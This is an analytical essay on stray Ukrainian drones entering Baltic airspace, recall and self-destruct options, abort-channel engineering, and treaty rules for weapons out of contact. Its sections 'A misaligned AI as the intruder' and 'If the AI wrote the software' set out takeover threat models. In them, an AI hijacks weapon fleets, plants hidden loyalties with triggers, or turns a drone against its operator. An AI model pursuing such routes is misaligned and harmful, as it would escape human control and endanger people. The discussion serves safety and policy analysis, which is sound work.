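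If Kairišs is right, the drone's navigation took it to the wrong country and its target recognition then worked as designed. The Russian crew in Zaporizhzhia had limited their drone's choice to objects at one petrol station, but such a limit works only if the drone calculates its position correctly. If the drone's files survived the explosion, they might show whether it was looking for tanks.

### Could anyone have stopped them?

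A drone crossing a border by mistake is evidence only about its navigation, so we have to judge whether operators could call it back from what happens afterwards, while people are watching it on radar.

The governments involved have not publicly described a live link on these drones, and the flight of 19 May suggests that the drone had no working one. European Pravda's *Estonia shoots down "stray" drone for first time, likely Ukrainian* (2026) puts the shoot-down about 80 kilometres from the Russian border, a distance the drone would have covered in half an hour at an assumed 160 kilometres an hour. Air surveillance units tracked it throughout, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026).

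Half an hour would have been enough time to phone Kyiv and have the crew turn the drone around. Ukraine may have had a link to the drone but no procedure for using it this way. The crew might not have noticed the problem themselves, because any position a spoofed drone sends back is false.

In early May, Estonia's defence minister at the time, Hanno Pevkur, said the easiest solution to the stray drones was for Ukraine to control its drones better. Euromaidan Press' *Estonia tells Ukraine to control its own drones* (2026) reports that he mentioned changing their trajectories and using "kill switches" that would destroy a drone "remotely and automatically" if it left its course. Inbox.eu's *Estonia expressed concerns to Kyiv over drone incursions* translates him as saying that the drones already have these switches. The context suggests he was proposing them, because the two countries' ministers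 were still discussing self-destruct systems after several drones had crashed.

The known endings show little sign of a working device:

| Drone | How its flight ended | Did a self-destruct device work? |
|---|---|---|
| Krāslava, 25 March | Exploded | Possibly |
| Auvere, 25 March | Hit a chimney 2 km from the border | No, but it had little time |
| Rēzekne, 7 May | Hit an oil depot 40 km from the border | No |
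| Lithuania, mid-May | Crashed, with explosives found near the debris | No |
| Estonia, 19 May | Romanian jet shot it down | No |
| Latvia, 8 June | French jet shot it down | No |

The Krāslava drone is the only possible success. Army Technology reports, after speaking to Latvia's defence ministry, that the drone "self-detonated" and broke apart. But the same article says it crash-landed, and OSW also reports a crash. An ordinary impact fuse would leave similar debris if it went off when a lost drone hit the ground. Latvia's acoustic sensors picked up both the flight and the explosion, so their recordings might show whether the drone blew up in the air. A mid-air explosion would still not prove that the drone had detected its mistake, because a timer or a fault, such as a faulty fuse, could have set off the charge.

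A boundary limit is a software rule that makes a drone turn back or destroy itself when it reaches a line on the map. *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (Myronyshena, 2026) describes a drone that flew towards the Estonian city of Narva on 1 September but returned to Russia before reaching the border. A boundary limit could explain the turn, but so could a planned change of course or the return of a genuine satellite signal. Another drone entered south-eastern Estonia about half an hour later.

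The drone at Rēzekne had no working boundary limit, but an ordinary one might not have kept it out of Latvia. The software compares the border with the drone's own estimate of its position, so it does nothing if the drone has drifted into Latvia while its estimate still places it over Russia. Pevkur's automatic kill switch would have the same problem if it relied on that estimate to detect a deviation, and a remote switch would need a link that jamming might already have cut.

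A device could instead react when a flight lasts too long, or when the camera, satellite receiver and inertial sensors give conflicting readings. But if it were too sensitive, Russian jamming could make Ukrainian drones destroy themselves on the way to their targets.

### What Ukraine changed

After the shoot-down of 19 May, Pevkur said he had told Ukraine to send its drones "as far from NATO territory as possible", according to Newswav's *Europe's risk from Ukrainian drones* (2026). Two days later Poland's defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said Ukraine "must be more precise". *Russia very unlikely to escalate after Ukraine uses NATO airspace* (Petric, 2026) reports that Finland's defence minister had already told his Ukrainian counterpart that drones should not enter NATO countries.

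Ukraine apologised, offered to send air defence experts and kept attacking the ports. On 2 June it agreed to cooperate more closely with Estonia on unmanned systems, according to Euromaidan Press' *Svyrydenko and Michal expand drone cooperation after weeks of stray UAVs*. A Ukrainian official told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine was in "daily contact" with its Baltic allies about possible preventive measures but declined to specify them. Ukraine says it already chooses routes that minimise the risk to its allies. It has not publicly confirmed fitting kill switches or moving its routes farther from the border, and drones were still entering Estonia on 27 November.

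The publicly known changes are to navigation. C4ISRNET reports that newer Ukrainian long-range drones have antennas that filter out false satellite signals, as well as cameras and inertial backups. This equipment should keep more drones on course, but it doesn't let a crew recall one that strays.

For now, the country a stray drone enters has to stop it. Herem says Estonia has weapons that can destroy drones, but that it would need over 1,000 people on duty all year to keep those weapons on constant alert in peacetime.

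## Theory: does disconnection trade one danger for another?

If the drone that a Romanian jet shot down over Estonia had carried a working link, its crew might have turned it round. An intruder who had broken into that link might instead have sent it into a city. The argument that disconnection exchanges one danger for another has four steps:

1. To commandeer a drone, an intruder needs a way to get instructions into it.
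2. A link is one such way, and the only one that can carry fresh orders to many drones already in flight.
3. Removing the link therefore reduces the number of drones that an intruder can seize at once.
4. The owner's order to stop travels over the same link, so removing the link blocks that order as well.

The logic is sound, but it does not show how large either effect is. Disconnection does not prevent tampering before take-off, so it may protect fewer drones than it seems to. Losing the ability to order a drone to stop makes no difference if the owner would not have noticed the error before impact.

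### Always and never

Nuclear planners have faced a similar conflict for decades. *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, Feaver's 2017 testimony to the US Senate, calls it the always/never dilemma. Feaver explains that deterrence works only if the president can always order a nuclear strike, even after a devastating attack. But an accidental or unauthorised detonation must never happen, because even one could set off a catastrophic escalation. Scott Sagan, quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, wrote that the commands in charge of the weapons "have been asked to do the impossible".

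Measures that help meet one demand can make the other harder to meet. If leaders authorize local commanders in advance to fire, an enemy cannot disarm the country by killing its leaders, but a commander confused in battle may fire by mistake. Arceneaux argues that delegating this authority early in a crisis endangers stability. Launching a disconnected drone is similar on a much smaller scale, because the crew hands the remaining decisions to the software before anyone knows what the drone will encounter.

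For a drone, "always" means reaching the target despite jamming, and disconnection helps with that. Its effect on "never", the avoidance of wrong strikes, is mixed. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016) distinguishes unauthorised launches, which someone orders without the right to do so, perhaps through a cyberattack; mistaken launches, which the president orders because of a false warning; and accidental launches, which a technical fault causes. Disconnection keeps outsiders from giving a drone unauthorised orders in flight, but it makes mistakes and accidents worse because nobody can correct them after launch. Even an army that cared only about avoiding wrong strikes would have to ask which of these failures was more likely.

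The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. A stray drone kills a few people at most, so armies tolerate far more errors with drones.

### Bombers and missiles

A bomber's crew can turn back if new orders arrive, but the Union of Concerned Scientists points out that missiles, once launched, cannot be recalled or retargeted and carry no self-destruct device. Yet being able to recall a weapon does not make it safe. From 1961 the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. It stopped in 1968 after several accidents, the last of which scattered plutonium in Greenland.

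Missiles on test flights usually carried self-destruct explosives that a safety officer could set off by radio. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the writer Eric Schlosser, who found that the US Strategic Air Command refused to fit them to operational missiles because the Soviets might find a way to detonate them all in flight. General Power, who led the command, warned that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let enemy agents "dud" the weapon.

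This is much the same as the security case for disconnected drones, but Power was worried about losing the missiles. The Soviets could not have used a self-destruct device to turn the missiles on American cities, whereas a drone's ordinary control link can carry orders to attack its owner.

### One error in every drone

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), written for the Center for a New American Security, gives the fullest account of the opposite danger. According to Scharre, people must be able to predict what an autonomous weapon will do, and correct it when it does something else, in order to control it. The damage a failing weapon can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it keeps failing before somebody can intervene.

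Every copy of an autonomous weapon runs the same software, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them, and a whole fleet could make the same mistake. Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of people would all make the same mistake in the same way.

He compares two weapons that attack radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar whose position the crew roughly knows. The Harpy, a single-use drone, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If either began to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the crews could stop launching it, but they might be unable to recall the Harpies already in the air.

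Keeping a person in charge does not prevent every error. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries fired in 11 engagements and shot down friendly aircraft in two of them, although people were in the chain of decision both times. Scharre argues that the crews then regained control, while a Patriot that nobody could stop might have gone on firing. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* argues that the risk of very fast friendly fire gives armies their own reason to keep a human as a fail-safe.

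The most dangerous weapon in Scharre's comparison is a drone that carries several missiles and could keep attacking the wrong targets until it had fired them all. A one-use drone can hit only one wrong target, so the damage from an error shared across a fleet of FPV drones or Molniyas depends on how many the crews launch before someone discovers it.

### How long is the recall window?

The recall window is at most the remaining distance divided by the drone's speed. The distances and speeds in this table are assumed round numbers. The other times come from Scharre and the Union of Concerned Scientists.

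| Weapon | Assumed distance and speed | Time to impact | Can the owner reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone after lock-on | 400 m at 25 m/s | 16 seconds | Only if the link holds |
| HARM | None needed | About 4.5 minutes | No |
| Nuclear missile between the US and Russia | None needed | About 30 minutes | No |
| Harpy | None needed | Over 2.5 hours | Perhaps not |
| Long-range attack drone | 1,000 km at 180 km/h | About 5 hours 33 minutes | Usually not |

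The owner must also notice the error, decide what to do and send the order within that time. Sixteen seconds may be enough for a pilot with clear video to see that a truck is an ambulance, but not to ask anyone else. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes two false alarms in which staff at American warning centres took eight minutes to sort through confusing data. A long-range drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour would cover only 24 kilometres in that time.

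When a terminal-guidance drone loses its link after lock-on, its owner therefore loses a few seconds in which to change course, while the owner of a disconnected long-range drone loses hours. Unfortunately, links are easiest to maintain on short flights, when the owner has the least time to use them.

### What a link would save

Suppose that 200 long-range drones are halfway through their flight, with more than two and a half hours left, when their owner discovers that all of them have the wrong target. A link that reaches 80% of them would let the owner stop 160 of the attacks, whereas the owner could stop none without a link.

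An intruder who could forge orders over that link might reach the same 160. Let *e* be the chance that the owner discovers such an error during a flight, and *s* the chance that an intruder takes over the link. If a seized drone does *k* times as much harm as one with the wrong target, the link reduces the expected harm only when

*e* > *k* × *s*

If a seized drone does ten times as much harm as one acting on an error, perhaps because it attacks its own side, the link is worth having only when discoverable errors are more than ten times as likely as seizures. Nobody has published reliable figures for either. Recorded incidents include dozens of stray drones and no seizure of a whole fleet, which favours the link, but they involve armies that had little reason to steal drones. The calculation also leaves out jamming, the main reason armies cut the link.

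A link saves far fewer drones when the error enters before launch. If crews load 500 drones a day with corrupted data and take three days to discover it, 1,500 drones are affected, with or without a link. Most of those have already crashed or hit something by then. The number still in the air is the launch rate multiplied by the flight time. If launches are spread evenly over the day and flights last about five and a half hours, that is about 116 drones. A link that reaches 80% of them saves 93, or 6% of the 1,500. With ten-minute flights, only three or four drones are in the air at once.

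The link could save many more drones by helping crews discover the problem sooner. If live video let them notice it after one day instead of three, they would launch 500 corrupted drones instead of 1,500. That would save 1,000 drones, more than ten times as many as the abort order saves.

A crew needs only a signal from the drone to notice an error. A drone with a video transmitter and no receiver would let its crew watch the attack without giving an intruder any way to send it orders. The crew could not stop a drone that made an error, but they could keep the next one from launching. However, jammers can block the video, and transmitting makes the drone easier to detect.

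### A misaligned AI as the intruder

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, describes in some detail how somebody might take over automated weapons. It focuses mainly on people who use AI to seize power, and it assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as hacking and weapons design. It briefly mentions misaligned AI, which might help people stage a coup and later take power from them. But an AI acting for itself could also use the methods the paper describes.

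One method is to hack many weapons at once, disabling some and seizing others. Forethought argues that even a large arsenal could be vulnerable to this, because its weapons may be less varied than they look. If one company's AI is much better than any other at designing weapons, it may design most of them and reuse the same software. A few flaws could then be enough to compromise the majority.

Another is to build a hidden loyalty into an AI system long before an army buys any weapons. The compromised system helps create its successors, which inherit the loyalty and eventually design or run the weapons. The weapons work properly in testing but later serve whoever planted the loyalty. Forethought thinks the army might fail to detect this, especially if only the supplier can inspect the software.

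In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman describes a takeover in which AI uses cyberattacks to seize physical infrastructure and builds mechanical armies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, expects that AI won't need cyberattacks to take control. According to Rodriguez's summary of his view, competition will push countries to build robot economies run by superintelligent AI, and a handful of AI systems will then control the robot armies too.

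These sources do not discuss disconnection, but their reasoning suggests it would stop an AI from seizing drones in flight through a link. The AI could still get into the computers that prepare the drones' missions, where the shared flaws Forethought describes would matter just as much. Disconnection would also do nothing about an AI that people had already put in charge of launching the drones.

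A drone that stays connected to its operator may still not follow orders. Asia Times recounts an American officer's hypothetical scenario in which a drone destroys the tower that relays its operator's commands.

### If the AI wrote the software

If a misaligned AI helped write the target-recognition code, or prepared the terrain images and target list, disconnection protects the AI's work from the drone's owner, who cannot watch the flight or correct it.

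Disconnection also restricts the AI. Forethought warns that someone could order secretly loyal weapons to act at any time, but a drone without a receiver cannot receive that order in flight. The AI would have to put the whole plan into the files beforehand, including its trigger, which could be a date, a place or something the camera recognises, as in the backdoor experiments. If circumstances changed after launch, the AI could not adjust the plan.

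It also couldn't use the whole fleet at once. On the chosen day, only drones already in the air and those launched before people realised what was happening could take part. At 500 long-range launches a day, that means about 116 drones, plus another 21 for every hour it took people to realise.

Whether the owner or the AI loses more from disconnection therefore depends on the AI's goal. In a single strike prepared in advance, the AI loses almost nothing, while the owner loses the only chance to intervene. A long campaign that has to respond to events would be much harder for the AI to run with drones that cannot receive orders.

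The owner's best chance to prevent either is before launch. Forethought recommends that armies use AI from several independent projects to develop their weapons. If five suppliers each provided 100 of the 500 drones and the AI had corrupted one supplier's software, 300 drones would be affected in three days instead of 1,500. This wouldn't help if all five suppliers used the same corrupted recognition network. Limits set before launch, such as a maximum flight time, would also help, unless the AI had written the code that enforces them.

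### Stopping the launches

One objection to most of this argument is that people can stop launching one-use drones with short flights. If every flight lasts ten minutes, the danger from the whole fleet ends ten minutes after the last launch, with or without a link. Scharre accepts that crews can limit the damage from one-use weapons this way. The objection is nearly decisive for FPV drones and still fairly strong for a Molniya, whose flight may last half an hour.

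This argument is much weaker for drones that fly for five hours or wait beside a road for weeks. It also depends on people deciding on each launch. The Fourth Law's planned sentry drones would remove that safeguard by taking off by themselves, and so would the AI-run armies that Kokotajlo expects.

Grounding a fleet is also risky, because troops who rely on drones to hold off an assault cannot easily go without them for three days while engineers examine the software. The break-in at the "1001" servers suggests that an enemy might even gain by making an army falsely believe its drones were corrupted.

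### An order that can only stop the drone

Another option is to keep a receiver on the drone that accepts only an abort order. An intruder who forged that order could stop drones but not steer them. The drone would not need to transmit, so an enemy direction finder would have no signal from it to follow.

In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, Frankel (1990) proposed this for nuclear missiles. Each missile would hold a secret, random 32-digit binary number and would destroy itself if it received the same number. There are more than 4 billion such numbers, so if the missile allowed 100 attempts, an enemy guessing at random would have about one chance in 43 million of destroying it.

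Frankel worried more about someone stealing the codes than guessing them. He suggested changing them regularly and splitting each one between several command centres, so that a spy in one place could not obtain a whole code. He also proposed a "disable code" that would permanently switch off the missile's destruct receiver once the leaders had irrevocably decided to attack.

Capture is a bigger problem for drones, since Ukraine has already read unencrypted files from intact Molniyas. If every drone had its own code, a captured drone would reveal only that code. Digital signatures would be better still, because each drone would carry only the key for checking orders, which can't be used to forge them.

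Jamming is harder to solve. Frankel calculated that a satellite could reach a missile with 12 watts, but he compared the signal only with the receiver's own electrical noise. His satellite is about 42,000 kilometres away, and its dish concentrates the power by a factor of 158. If a drone relied on the same signal, a 10-watt jammer with a plain antenna 42 kilometres away would produce jamming about 5,300 times as strong as the signal.

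An abort order could survive that, because it is so short. A transmitter can spread a few bits over a wide band, and a receiver that knows the pattern can recover them while suppressing most of the jamming. In an ideal system, the advantage is the bandwidth divided by the number of bits sent per second:

tolerable J/S = bandwidth / (bit rate × required margin)

At Frankel's 160 bits per second, with a bandwidth of 10 megahertz and a tenfold margin, the receiver tolerates a ratio of 6,250, just enough to beat the jammer. If the transmitter spent ten seconds sending the 32-bit code instead of a fifth of a second, the jammer would have to come within about 5.5 kilometres to block it. But a 1-kilowatt jammer could still block it from 55 kilometres if nothing stood in the way.

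Real equipment would do worse than this, but the calculation suggests an abort channel could work for much of a long flight and fail near well-defended targets. Ten seconds is negligible in a flight of five and a half hours but is most of the 16 seconds after lock-on.

The designer must also decide what the drone does when it receives no signal. If it attacks unless it receives an abort order, a jammer can block the order. If it instead needs continuous permission to attack, a jammer can stop the attack, and the army loses the benefit of disconnection. Feaver describes a weapon that does not work when its owner needs it as one that would "fail impotent". Armies that cut the link to defeat jamming would presumably let the drone attack without a signal. Their abort channel would then work only where jamming was weak, though that may well be the case for a stray drone deep in a neighbour's airspace.

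The Strategic Air Command's old fear also remains, because somebody with the right codes could stop every drone in the air. They could not use the abort channel to turn the fleet against its owner. Stopping the drones would be valuable to an AI or a group of plotters with forces of their own, since the hackers Forethought describes succeed partly by disabling the weapons they cannot seize. It would be much less useful to an intruder who needs the drones. Frankel's disable code would protect against stolen abort codes, but after using it the owner could not correct a mistake discovered later. An intruder who stole the disable code could also prevent the owner from aborting.

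Drone crews would have to trust the device too. Frankel found retired submarine commanders "extremely uncomfortable" with such a device, mainly because it might make the weapons more complicated and less reliable. Feaver warns that the more tightly senior leaders control weapons, the more reason their subordinates have to get around the controls. A crew that suspected the abort receiver was bringing down its aircraft could remove the receiver.

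For some missions, the drone could instead return to contact before any attack. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a reconnaissance drone that carries on with preset tasks when jamming cuts its link. If it finds a target, it flies back towards its operator until the link returns, reports the position and waits for new instructions, so people can decide whether to attack. The target may have moved by then. A jamming crew can also exploit the return flight, which is how the Ukrainian unit made Russian drones run out of fuel.

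## Law and policy for weapons that are out of contact

Long before armies had drones, navies used weapons they could not control once released. Because a drifting sea mine is dangerous wherever the current carries it, the eighth Hague Convention of 1907 set requirements for the mine itself. It forbade states to lay drifting contact mines unless the mines became harmless "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to control them". Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes when they missed their target. Such rules are evidence of what governments think they can demand of a weapon that nobody can call back.

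If states applied the one-hour rule to drones, a Molniya would comply because it flies for only about half an hour. A long-range drone that takes five and a half hours to reach its target would break the rule unless its crew kept control for most of the flight. That seems too strict for a drone flying to a place its crew chose, because a drifting mine has no destination. The torpedo rule fits better. It would require a drone that missed its target and came down elsewhere to be harmless. The drone that crashed in Lithuania in mid-May, with explosives near its debris, would have broken this rule.

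The convention had large gaps. It applied to a war only if every country fighting in it had joined, and states without suitable mines merely promised to convert their old ones as soon as possible. In March 2022 the Turkish and Romanian navies had to deal with mines that had drifted across the Black Sea, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each other for the mines.

Amended Protocol II, the 1996 treaty rules on landmines, is more precise, and both Russia and Ukraine have accepted it. At least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, usually by running down a battery, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible".

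The negotiators accepted that safeguards sometimes fail and agreed on a permitted failure rate. No treaty sets a similar rate for drones, though some drones are becoming more like mines. The protocol defines a mine as a munition placed on or near the ground that explodes because a person or vehicle is present, close by or touching it. A fibre-optic drone that waits beside a road for its pilot's command does not fit that definition. A drone that activated itself and attacked a passing truck might fit, although a lawyer could argue that it is no longer on the ground when it explodes.

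The general law of war is much less specific about weapons in flight. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, but it does not require the attacker to use a weapon that can be called off. Gunners cannot recall a shell either, but a shell lands within a minute or two, while a crew may lose sight of a long-range drone for hours. Very little can become apparent to a crew that receives nothing from its drone, so the duty to cancel has almost no effect on a disconnected attack.

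### The American directive

The most relevant national rule is Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The department issued it in 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. The new version was apparently still in force in 2026, when Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, cited the directive's current terms in an article for the Modern War Institute.

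Under the directive, an autonomous weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement." A drone with no link cannot obtain that input, so the policy requires it to stop if it cannot stay within the limits. The 2012 edition mentioned only time, and the 2023 edition added the area and the surrounding conditions.

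How much preset limits restrict a commander depends on how wide they are. The Federalist Society's *Advancements in Drone Warfare Create New Challenges in Fielding Lethal Autonomous Weapons* argues that limits on area and time programmed before launch may satisfy the directive's demand for human judgment, even if nobody intervenes during the flight. That reading is plausible, but it would cover a drone sent to search a whole district for an hour as well as one sent to a single car park, because the directive sets no maximum area or time.

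Under the 2012 edition, a weapon that normally attacks only targets picked by a person was also not to start selecting its own when communications failed. The Hornet may start selecting its own targets when jamming cuts its link, which is the behavior that rule was meant to prevent. Pentagon policy does not bind Ukraine, and the Pentagon can change it without anyone else's approval.

### The UN talks

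States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the landmine rules. On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of governmental experts adopted by consensus a report that defines a lethal autonomous weapon. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), an analysis by the lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes the definition, which requires that the weapon be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

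Just before the adoption, the group's chair said that the definition covers a weapon that is given a class of targets and selects which objects to hit, according to a machine transcript from the United Nations. It does not cover an attack on a particular enemy formation, because the attackers have chosen that specific group of targets themselves. A drone with a list of object types, like the Molniya at Zaporizhzhia, would therefore count if Ukraine's account of its code is right. Ordinary terminal guidance would not, because the pilot has already picked the target.

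The chair also stressed that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its makers designed it for. A drone that can work with or without a pilot would presumably count even while a pilot is flying it. Sari worries about networks, because the weapon may be a loose combination of parts "operating together". A distant sensor might then become part of the weapon, and need its own legal review, merely because it could supply a target.

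The most relevant wording for a drone that is out of contact is in an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025. Under that draft, states were to limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks. They were to keep the weapon within "a defined perimeter" and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. They were also to ensure that people could switch such weapons off in good time "and/or" that the weapons had a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

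Because of the "and/or", a drone that nobody can reach would satisfy the clause if it had a working self-destruct timer, just as a drifting mine could satisfy the Hague Convention. The draft used "should" for these measures and gave no figures for time, area or failure rate.

During the last week of talks, delegates argued over how much control to require after launch. One proposal would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Read literally, that would rule out disconnected drones. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the debate, Singapore's delegate calls the requirement impossible to put into practice, because an air defence system may have only seconds to react. This is a good objection for air defence, but it has little bearing on a drone that flies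 for five hours.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants binding rules, did not ask for a constant link between operator and weapon. Its delegate said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, not necessarily the weapon itself. But the ICRC objected to treating the proposed measures as optional. It pointed out that they already left out any maximum area or time, and that some required only that a user "can" impose a limit. Canada, by contrast, did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations.

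States changed the text considerably before adopting it. Austria complained a week later that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Turkey accepted the result on the understanding that it creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. So governments have come closest to agreeing on limits that people set before launch, with no consensus that anyone must be able to contact the weapon afterwards.

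### After the November conference

The treaty's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the states instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to work out an "instrument". They will decide only at the end whether it will be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

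In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the wording weakened during the final night. At about two in the morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold openly favours a treaty and regards the result as a failure, while the Swiss ambassador who presided called it a "significant step forward". These talks are unlikely to produce a binding rule on recalling or deactivating drones before 2028, and a single state can still block one then.

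In September, Russia's delegate had told a preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing argument for new limits, according to a machine transcript titled *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, from the United Nations. He called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. On that view, Russia could say that the crew at Zaporizhzhia exercised control by choosing the petrol station and the types of target. According to the Federalist Society article, Russia officially rejects weapons beyond meaningful human control but refuses to agree to any international guidelines.

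Ukraine officially requires a person to decide on every strike, but Mykhailo Fedorov has confirmed tests of a drone that chooses its own targets without a radio connection. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons. Russia voted against. Ukraine abstained, as did Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, whose airspace stray Ukrainian drones later entered. Small countries that expect to fight a much larger army may not want to give up a weapon that saves soldiers.

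### What should a drone do when its link fails?

Since treaties do not settle the matter, armies choose their own lost-link rules. Each has a price:

| Lost-link rule | Cost to the attack | Danger to people | What an enemy can exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Lowest | Nobody can correct a mistake | Decoys and false positions |
| Return | Attack fails unless the link comes back | Armed drone flies over its own side | Repeated jamming, which drains the battery |
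| Wait | Battery runs down and the target may leave | Drone comes down wherever its power ends | A slow or stationary drone is easier to shoot |
| Land or disarm | Attack fails and the drone is often lost | Low, if the disarming works | An intact drone to study |

Jajcay's tally allows a rough estimate of how many hits a team would lose if its drones disarmed whenever the link failed. If every drone with radio trouble had carried on successfully, his team might have hit with about 68 of every 100 sorties instead of 43. Disarming would therefore have lost up to 25 hits per 100 sorties, more than a third of the possible total. The true loss would be lower, because many drones lose their link before the pilot has found a target for them to continue towards.

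The rule could reasonably depend on how old the last human decision is. A Hornet at top speed covers its last 500 metres in nine seconds, and little is likely to change in that time, although a pilot still in contact might notice an ambulance. After half an hour, a moving target has probably gone and civilians may have arrived. An oil terminal will be in the same place five hours later, but the drone may not be where its software calculates, and the two governments may have agreed to a ceasefire.

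Returning is the best choice for a reconnaissance drone, which is worth keeping and does no harm on the way. Corbett's proposal at the Modern War Institute has reconnaissance drones do this. Returning is less attractive for an armed drone, since it would fly over friendly troops on the way home. A drone that can't return safely could turn off its fuse and land in a field chosen before launch, but only if it can still find the field.

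### Limits loaded before launch

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, Michael Carey proposes that people make most decisions before take-off. Carey is president of the American Society for AI, which works on rules for the technology. Requiring a person to approve every attack assumes a working link, enough time and an attentive operator, and Carey thinks the war in Ukraine has removed all three. He writes that an operator who approves a machine's targets within seconds is often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature".

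Under his scheme, testers first certify how reliably each type of drone performs each task. Commanders then divide the battlefield into cells, judge the risk in each and set the highest level of autonomy allowed there for a limited time. The crew loads this map before launch. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a suitably certified drone could attack a defined class of targets by itself. Near a hospital, it would need a higher certification or direct human control. The drone changes its behaviour when it crosses a cell boundary or reaches a set time, so it doesn't need a message from anyone.

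When the time runs out, the drone switches to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new permission. A drone with no link can't receive one in flight, so its attack is over. This follows the same principle as the Hague mine rule, except that a commander chooses the time limit. The army still has to decide what "most restrictive" means for a drone that is carrying explosives and must come down somewhere.

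Carey goes too far when he calls human approval "effectively dead". He accepts that fibre-optic drones keep their pilots connected but treats these drones as an exception, although Ukraine's National Guard says it now uses them more than any other kind.

His plan improves accountability. Each cell records who classified it, when, and when the classification expires, so an investigator can check whether the officer classified it correctly. But the plan relies on officers to classify cells honestly. A careful commander would have put the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in a high-risk cell, where a drone with no link could not have attacked it, but a crew that wanted to hit a petrol station in a city would have marked the cell low-risk.

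### When the drone has the wrong position

A boundary works only as well as the drone's navigation. Carey's answer is that engineers can measure how far a drone drifts and should not certify it for cells where the error could be too large. The safe way to apply this is to keep the drone from attacking near the edge of a cell, where it might really be outside. If the cell is a square of width *L* and the position error is at most *e*, then

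usable share of the cell = (1 − 2*e*/*L*)²

A drone with a heading error of 1 degree that checks its position against the ground every 50 kilometres can be wrong by about 900 metres. To be sure of staying inside its cell, it would have to keep that far from the edges, leaving 67% of the area usable in a cell 10 kilometres wide and 1% in a cell 2 kilometres wide. If it found no match for 600 kilometres, its error would reach 10.5 kilometres, and it could not use any cell less than 21 kilometres across. Protected zones would also have to expand to allow for the error. With a 900-metre error, the radius of a zone around a hospital would increase from 300 metres to 1.2 kilometres, covering 16 times the area.

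Carey's maps would therefore suit large empty areas much better than they would suit a front line where villages, troops and fields lie close together. His answer is also weaker against spoofing than against drift, because engineers can measure sensor drift on a test range, but an enemy chooses the false position and can make it look precise. The drone would need an independent check, such as a camera, and a rule for what to do when that check contradicts its estimated position.

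Time limits are more dependable. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by only a second or two a day and needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam it. But a time limit has to allow for the whole planned flight plus some delay from headwinds. The drone that hit the oil depot in Rēzekne may well have still been within any reasonable limit.

### Permissions that return slowly

Oktenli is concerned with what happens when conditions seem to improve. He imagines a drone searching an area its commander has approved. Its link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke obscures the camera, so the software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the drone receives one clean position, or the link returns for a second. If the software restores full permission at once, the enemy can pause its jamming to influence when the drone attacks.

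His rule is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately." Engineers use the same principle, called hysteresis, in a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off only at 21, so that it does not keep switching. For a weapon, the designers first list the conditions required for each kind of action, such as navigating, tracking or attacking. If a condition fails, the weapon immediately loses permission for that action. Depending on the mission, it regains permission only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, an independent sensor confirms the condition or an operator gives fresh approval. The restored permission applies only to the evidence that justified it, so a change of target or software cancels it. Testers attack the recovery process, for example with pulses of jamming, and record whether permission returns too early.

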